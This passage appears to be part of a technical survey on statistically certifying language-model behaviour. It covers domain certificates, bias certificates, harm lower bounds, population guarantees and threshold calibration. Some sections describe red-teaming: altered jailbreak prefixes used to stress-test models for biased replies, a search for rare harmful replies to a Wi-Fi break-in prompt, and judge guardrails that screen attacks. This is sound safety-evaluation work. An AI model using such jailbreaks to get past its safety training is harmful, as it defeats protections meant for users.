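A guide model trained from scratch needs a lot of text and may learn little beyond style and vocabulary. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which starts from Llama 3.2 1B, a model already trained on general text. Such a model gives high probabilities to fluent text on any subject, so PRISM fine-tunes it on 20,000 medical replies and 20,000 non-medical ones.

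Of the two best versions, PRISM-GA trains the guide to give medical replies a higher probability and other replies a lower one, while PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier and uses its score in place of $\log G(y)$. Among replies written by the main model, PRISM-GA rejected 97.6% of the off-topic ones and 3.1% of the medical ones, compared with 90.5% and 9.4% for VALID with its original guide.

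The gains are larger when the system also has to meet a domain certificate. In the next table, a medical question counts as correct only if the main model chooses the right option and the system would also accept the reference answer:

| | No certificate | Limit of $10^{-5}$ | Limit of $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
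| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The same method scored 66.7% in one paper and 31.8% in the other, probably because Zhang and colleagues used a more varied set of off-topic texts. The text with the highest bound in the set determines the threshold, so a domain certificate means little unless the operator also publishes the test set.

PRISM-BC's nearly perfect result should also be read with caution. The bound for each reply still holds, because the proof doesn't require the guide's values to add up to one. But the guide here is a classifier, which doesn't write text, so the operator can no longer limit the total by showing that the guide almost never goes off topic.

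Neither method can be trusted to detect false statements. Zhang and colleagues reversed the answers to medical questions and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false answers. PRISM-BC separated these from true answers with an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 80.1% for VALID and 84.1% for Llama 3.2 1B without fine-tuning. This is a clear improvement, but it falls short of PRISM-BC's almost perfect separation of medical from non-medical chats.

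### Comparing replies about different groups

Some properties depend on several replies at once. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a model prompts that differ only in a demographic term, such as "male" or "female", and use a detector to check whether the replies treat the groups differently. The certificate bounds the probability of unbiased replies when a random prefix precedes every prompt in the set.

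Some prefixes are random tokens. Others mix and alter jailbreaks, texts people have written to get around a model's safety training. For each set of prompts, Chaudhary and colleagues draw 50 prefixes and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval with 95% confidence. If the detector finds no bias in any of the 50 cases, the interval runs from 93% to 100%. The lower end is below the 94.2% calculated earlier for 50 successes in 50 trials because a two-sided interval splits the 5% error level between its ends.

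This table gives average bounds for 250 sentences about professions. The first column shows how often replies were unbiased after the main jailbreak in its original wording:

| | Original jailbreak | Random prefixes | Altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
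| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 appeared almost perfect when tested with the original jailbreak, but it failed on some altered versions. These models are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking. The method requires no access to weights, training or labels, and each certificate takes a minute or two. However, it needs 50 prefixes for every set of prompts, and the certificate covers the average over those prefixes, not the worst one.

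The bias detector is the weakest part, agreeing with people's judgements in only 76% of cases. If all the disagreements were biased replies that it had approved, a lower bound of 93% would fall to 69%. The correction that assumes equal error rates on biased and unbiased replies doesn't apply here. With error rates of 24%, a detector would approve at most 76% of cases on average, but this one approved nearly all of them for several models. The detector also counts refusals as unbiased, so a model that declined every request would get a perfect certificate.

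### Lower bounds on harm

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so even a fixed prompt can lead to a harmful reply once in a million attempts. Ordinary sampling will probably miss such a reply. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for these replies and add up their probabilities.

All possible replies form a tree that branches at every token. If the model starts with "Sure" 1% of the time and continues with something harmful in 20% of those cases, that harmful branch has a probability of 0.2%. If a search then finds another harmful branch with a probability of 0.05%, the total chance of harm is at least 0.25%, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

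Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful branches by comparing the model's hidden features on examples of harmful and harmless replies, then exploring the branches whose features most resemble the harmful ones. A poor guess wastes computation but can't make the bound false, so the result has no error level. The program must count each branch only once, but the printed procedure for the second half of the search doesn't remove a harmful branch after counting it.

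In one test, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful replies, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from zero to 9.2%. With the 20 most likely tokens available at each step, the search gave a proven lower bound of $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$ on that probability. The checker counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three tools, including Scapy, a general program for handling network traffic. It would therefore also count a reply that named Scapy and then refused to help.

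A lower bound like this can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, because more searching can only raise the bound. If the operator's limit is one harmful reply in a billion and the checker is right, the model has exceeded it by a factor of 43. If the search finds nothing, the bound is zero, and the true probability could still be anything up to 100%, because the harm may lie in unexplored branches.

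Safety requires an upper bound, which is much harder to get for rare events. By sampling, the operator would need about 70 million harmless replies in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that harm is rarer than $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$. The operator could also add up the probabilities of harmless replies in the tree and subtract the total from one. But any one long reply is very improbable. A million harmless replies, each with a probability of $10^{-12}$, would lower the bound only from 100% to 99.9999%. Both methods also cover only one prompt, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

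## Guarantees for a whole population of prompts

A service that runs each prompt only once has no perturbed copies with which to certify that prompt. For a population-level guarantee, the operator can do all the sampling before deployment. Zhou and colleagues build such a guarantee from their example-level certificates. Perturbing each calibration prompt once and counting the changed answers is simpler and gives a much stronger result.

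### From certified prompts to a population

Suppose a share $q$ of all prompts would pass the example-level test. The model is right on at least $1-\phi$ of the perturbations of each of these prompts, and in the worst case it is wrong on every perturbation of the other prompts. Its accuracy over random prompts and perturbations is therefore at least $(1-\phi)q$.

The operator doesn't know $q$, but can draw $m$ prompts at random and find that $s$ of them certify. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far $q$ is likely to lie below $s/m$. Combining the two steps gives Remark F.4 of Zhou and colleagues, which holds with probability at least $1-\psi$ over the draw of the prompts:

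$$\text{correctness under perturbation} \;\geq\; (1-\phi)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{s}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2m}}\right\}.$$

The remark also assumes that perturbations are independent of prompts. This is false in feature space, because the same typo moves different prompts by different amounts, but the argument above holds without this assumption.

The highest guarantee in the paper is for Qwen choosing titles for short stories in random layouts. After debiasing, 66 of 70 prompts certified. With $\phi = 0.1$ and $\psi = 0.05$, the square-root term is 0.162, so the guarantee is $0.9 \times (0.943 - 0.162)$, or 70.2%. With 70 prompts, the formula gives zero unless more than 16.2% of them certify, and at most 75.4%, when all of them do. After debiasing, the guarantee was still zero in 16 of the 35 combinations of model, task and type of perturbation.

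Hoeffding's inequality causes part of the loss. Since $s$ is a count of successes, the operator can use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead, which shows that at least 87.4% of prompts certify in Qwen's case and raises the guarantee to 78.7%. The next table makes the same change for three other tasks with random layouts. The last column gives the balanced accuracy that Zhou and colleagues observed on perturbed prompts after debiasing:

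| | Certified, out of 70 | Published guarantee | With Clopper–Pearson | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, story titles | 66 | 70.2% | 79% | 100% |
| Olmo, story titles | 60 | 62.5% | 69% | 99.8% |
| Llama, stereotypes | 26 | 18.8% | 25% | 74.3% |
| Llama, story endings | 2 | 0% | 0.5% | 95.7% |

A better inequality hardly helps in the last row, because only two prompts were certified. The formula treats the model as always wrong on the other 68, although the model was nearly always right on them.

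The published figures don't match the description of the experiment. Zhou and colleagues write that they measured the population guarantees on 30 held-out prompts. But the formula can't exceed 67.7% with 30 prompts, and they report 70.2% and 69.0% for Qwen's story titles. Their guarantees do match the certified shares among the 70 test prompts. The observed accuracies probably come from the held-out prompts, which would be a sound way to check the guarantees, since neither set was used to fit the correction.

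A more serious problem is that the formula treats every example-level certificate as true, although each is based on a limited number of perturbed copies. If each prompt had its own random copies and the test passed a fragile prompt at most 5% of the time, at most 5% of all prompts would be both fragile and certified. Allowing for them would lower the guarantee by at most 4.5 points. In the layout experiments, however, all the test prompts share the same 70 layouts, so one unlucky set of layouts could make many certificates false at once.

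*BEAVER* (2025) takes the same two steps without this weakness, because its bounds for each prompt are deterministic and only the choice of prompts is random. It estimates how often a model is risky, not how often it is safe. In one test, "risky" meant that the model had a more than 10% chance of outputting an address from the leaked Enron data. For each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky, with 95% confidence.

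### Perturbing each prompt once

In the direct method, the operator estimates stability from a random sample of prompts, without example-level certificates. The operator runs the model on each prompt and on one perturbed version of it, then counts the unchanged answers. Each pair of runs is an independent trial whose probability of success is the population's stability rate. If the answers to all 70 prompts in a sample stay the same, the stability rate is at least 95.8%, with 95% confidence, by the Clopper–Pearson bound. This requires no labels, and it takes 140 runs before deployment and no extra passes afterwards.

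That figure measures stability rather than correctness, which Remark F.4 covers, but an operator who has labels can count right answers in the same way. Getting 70 right out of 70 also gives 95.8%, compared with 75.4% from Remark F.4. The held-out prompts also show how much weaker the guarantees from Remark F.4 are. Qwen's balanced accuracy on the perturbed story titles was 100%, so one copy of each of the 30 prompts would have supported a guarantee of 90.5%. For Llama's story endings, 29 right answers out of 30 would have given about 85% instead of zero.

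Extra runs are more useful on new prompts than on more copies of the old ones. Suppose an operator makes 70 copies of each of 70 prompts, and 490 of the 4,900 answers change. If these were independent trials, the upper bound on the true rate of change would be 10.7%. But if seven prompts account for all the changes, the sample contains seven failures among 70 prompts, and the upper bound is 18%. Each prompt also needs its own randomly drawn layout, because if every prompt gets the same new layout, the result covers only that layout.

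The direct method can't show how failures are spread across prompts. With a stability rate of 95.8%, every prompt might fail on 4.2% of its perturbations, or 4.2% of prompts might fail on all of theirs. The average limits the number of fragile prompts, since no more than 42% can fail on a tenth or more of their perturbations. But the operator can't tell which prompts those are, and a customer can't tell whether a particular answer came from one of them.

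### A threshold on the margin

The operator can narrow the claim by using the predicted-label margin, which every run provides without extra computation. The system accepts a prompt if its margin reaches a threshold and passes the others to a person. This is a form of selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Researchers usually measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but an operator without labels can measure the share that change.

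Suppose the operator fixes a threshold, then runs 1,000 unlabelled prompts and one perturbed copy of each. 600 prompts have margins above the threshold, and the answer changes for 12 of them. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound then gives 95% confidence that a random perturbation would change the answer for at most 3.2% of prompts with margins above the threshold. After deployment, the system only has to compare each prompt's margin with the threshold.

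The method doesn't need the mean or variance of the shifts, and the bound holds even if the margin predicts stability poorly. In that case, the operator has to reject more prompts to reach the same target, or finds that no threshold reaches it.

The guarantee can also cover prompts that already contain a typo when they arrive. During calibration, the operator applies the threshold to the margin of the perturbed copy and checks whether the model gives that copy the same answer as the clean original. The bound then covers incoming perturbed prompts without requiring their clean versions. Calibration still requires clean originals and a realistic distribution of typos.

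The threshold in this example was fixed in advance. An operator who tries 20 thresholds on the same data and keeps the best may be choosing one that did well by chance. Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021, corrects for this. It accepts a threshold only if a test rejects the hypothesis that the threshold's risk is above the target, and it makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of tests. With 20 thresholds, each test has an error level of 0.25%, which raises the upper bound for 12 changes among 600 prompts from 3.2% to 4.2%.

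Two other ways of choosing the threshold weaken the guarantee less. The operator can pick the threshold on half the prompts and test it on the other half, where six changes among 300 would give a bound of 3.9%. Alternatively, the operator can test thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the procedure can accept a threshold that misses the target only if it passes the earliest such threshold in the order, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

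The theory behind these methods doesn't depend on who supplies the answers. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) defines the risk of a threshold $\lambda$ as

$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(p_\lambda(x), y)\big],$$

where $p_\lambda(x)$ is the system's output, $y$ is the reference answer and $\ell$ is a loss, such as 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. The aim is to find a threshold whose risk stays below a limit on new prompts from the same distribution. In most applications a person supplies $y$. For stability, $y$ can be the model's own answer to the unperturbed prompt.

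Most existing work on language models uses labels, in the form of correct answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 20 thresholds for Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of questions, and uses labels at each stage of certification. It also compares its own method, which limits only the average risk over possible calibration sets, with Learn then Test, which limits the risk with high probability for the calibration set at hand.

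It's unclear whether anyone has published the label-free version for prompt perturbations. Its parts are all standard, so the main uncertainty is how many prompts would be accepted at a useful target. Zhou and colleagues could probably find out from their existing data, which include logits for clean and perturbed versions of the same prompts.

Margins aren't available for every model. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that Anthropic's interface for Claude has no option to return token probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. They select a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each request, for a model that screens out attacks. They write a fixed pool of $N$ prompts and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on each one's rate of missed attacks at an error level of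 $\psi/N$. They keep the prompts whose bound is below the limit and pick the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. Their method needs labels, but an operator could compare the stability of several prompt templates in the same way without them.

### Why other prompts can't certify this one

The 3.2% bound applies only on average over accepted prompts. Without further assumptions, no method can use the same calibration data to certify each new prompt individually.

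Suppose a method uses only the calibration results and a single run of the new prompt, and is guaranteed to certify a fragile prompt at most 5% of the time, whatever the prompt and the model. Take a prompt so rare that it almost certainly doesn't appear in the calibration set, and two models that give identical results in every run the operator makes, although one is stable at this prompt and the other is fragile. The method has the same data in both cases, so it must certify the prompt equally often for both models. The guarantee for the fragile model therefore limits it to 5% for the stable one too. The operator would do just as well by ignoring the data and certifying 5% of prompts at random.

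Conformal prediction uses calibration data to produce sets of answers that contain the right one with a stated average probability. Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012 that if such a method guarantees that probability for each individual input, without assumptions about the data, its sets must usually include nearly every possible answer.

To overcome this limit, the operator needs information about the prompt itself or an assumption that connects it to other prompts. The information can come from perturbed copies or from bounds calculated from the weights. The assumption might be that prompts with similar features shift by similar amounts. Debiasing relies on this kind of regularity and worked on many tasks, so the assumption isn't unreasonable. But a certificate based on it is only as reliable as the assumption, which the operator can't check at a prompt that has never been perturbed.

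A compromise is to ask for a guarantee that covers every large group of prompts. Suppose that no more than 10% of answers may change in any group that makes up at least 5% of prompts. It is enough for no more than 0.5% of all answers to change, because a group that large with more than 10% of its answers changed would push the overall rate above 0.5% by itself. Showing that the overall rate is this low takes 598 unchanged answers in a row. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani studied the same compromise for prediction sets in 2021 and found that, if the groups can be arbitrary, no assumption-free method can do much better than this crude one.

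Guarantees are easier for groups that the operator lists in advance. An average rate of change of 3.2% could hide a rate of 40% among Portuguese messages if these make up only 5% of the total. To rule this out for ten languages, the operator can test each one at an error level of 0.5%. If the answers to 51 prompts in each language all stay the same, the rate of change is below 10% in every language, with 95% confidence overall.

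### Average scores for each category

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, group inputs by correct answer. Their tool extends RoMA, which fits a bell curve to the runner-up's confidence under perturbation. It draws inputs from one category, runs RoMA on each one the model classifies correctly, averages the scores and uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the error. They tested an image classifier with about 800,000 weights on 100 pictures per category. The average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

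The reported probability of an average being wrong by more than five points is below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for airplanes. For 100 scores anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that this probability is at most 61%. The reported figures are much lower because they are based on the assumption that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, which excludes rare but very fragile pictures.

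For example, suppose 5.1% of the pictures in a category score zero and the others score nearly 100%. A random sample of 100 has a 0.5% chance of containing none of the pictures that score zero, and the estimate would then be more than five points too high. That chance is about a thousand times the limit reported for airplanes. Counting changed answers, with one perturbation per input, would avoid both this assumption and the bell curve.

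The sample must also represent the category. For airplanes, Levy and colleagues used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, so the highest score in the study is weak evidence about other aircraft. An operator who took all the calibration prompts from one large customer would have the same problem.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose gRoMA as a basis for regulation. An authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of perturbations, and the developer would have to show that the system stays within that probability over that range. Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size beforehand, but they don't give the result. If the limit were one failure in a billion inputs, the developer would need about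 $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ samples for 99% confidence, even if none of them failed. Clopper–Pearson would reduce this to 4.6 billion.

### Passing under every type of perturbation

An operator may not know which perturbations customers will produce, or how often. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem for attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker chooses settings such as the number of steps the attack takes. For given settings, the risk is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. PROSAC declares a model safe only if the risk is below a limit for every permitted choice of settings.

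For each setting, the method calculates a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few failures if the true risk were above the limit. The model passes if even the largest p-value is below the error level. The method needs no correction for the number of settings, because if the risk is too high at one setting, the model can pass only if the test for that setting gives the wrong result. Learn then Test needs a correction because a single lucky result can make it accept a bad threshold.

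Feng and colleagues tested nine image models on 1,000 labelled pictures, with a risk limit of 10% and an error level of 5%. At these values, a model passes a setting if the attack succeeds on no more than about 80 pictures. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Feng and colleagues didn't test language models.

When there are too many settings to try, PROSAC uses a search algorithm to estimate the largest p-value. The proof accounts for an incomplete search by lowering the error level, but the size of this reduction depends on an unspecified constant, so an operator can't calculate it. Testing every setting on a short list avoids this problem. The guarantee also covers only the attack that was tested, and a better one might succeed on more pictures.

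The test can work without labels. Whenever a model is right before an attack and wrong afterwards, its answer has changed, so the share of changed answers is never lower than PROSAC's risk, and an upper limit on that share is also an upper limit on the risk. The attack has to try to change the model's own answer, which is the same as the label for every picture the model gets right.

For prompts, the settings could be layouts, typos and invisible characters. If each type changes fewer than 10% of answers, so does any mixture in which each prompt receives one type. Levy and Perl suggest a less strict alternative, weighting each failure rate by how often its conditions occur. Suppose typos change at most 2% of answers and layouts at most 8%. If 90% of perturbations are typos and the rest are layouts, the overall rate is at most 2.6%. If customers later produce typos and new layouts equally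 often, the limit rises to 5%, which the operator can work out without running the model again.

### When a calibration expires

All these guarantees may fail if a new product or a new group of customers changes the distribution of prompts. If 5% of messages now come from a new source, and the rate of change was at most 3.2% on messages from the old sources, the overall rate could be as high as 8.0%.

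A new template can cause much larger problems. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold to keep the risk within 10%, then applied it to prompts in other templates. The risk was 7.8% with a more formal template but 20.3% with one that asked for reasoning. Choosing a new threshold on examples from the reasoning template reduced the risk to 6.7%. This experiment measured wrong answers, but a threshold for stability could also fail because a template changes the model's scores.

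The operator can track the share of prompts above the threshold without labels or extra passes. If the share was 60% during calibration and is 75% a month later, something has changed. A steady share is less informative, because prompts can become more fragile without a change in their margins.

Model updates also invalidate the bound, and Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update or change in the system's domain. Recertifying with the direct method takes only 598 runs for a sample of 299 prompts. Noticing the update may be harder, as the unannounced change in GPT-5.4's accuracy showed.

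One solution is to keep testing during use. Perturbing one prompt in a thousand adds 0.1% to the number of runs, which slightly relaxes the rule against extra passes. Repeated tests also need a stricter error level. With 12 monthly tests, an error level of 0.4% per test keeps the probability of any false bound below 5%.

Old calibration prompts are still valid for testing a new model if nobody used them to develop it and customers still send similar prompts. They stop being a fair test if the operator looks at which ones failed, rewrites the template to fix those failures and then tests the new template on the same prompts, because it may work well only on them.

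Jawad and colleagues handle such repeated use with Guess-and-Check, a procedure that limits how much information about the protected data reaches a search. It first computes a bound on separate training data and uses the protected set only if that bound meets the target. If the training bound is more cautious than the result from the protected set, the procedure reports only that the check succeeded. Otherwise, it returns a rounded estimate, and later checks must use a stricter error level. Eventually no useful estimate is possible and the search must stop. This procedure is valuable when labels are expensive, but for a stability test, a busy service can usually collect new prompts instead.
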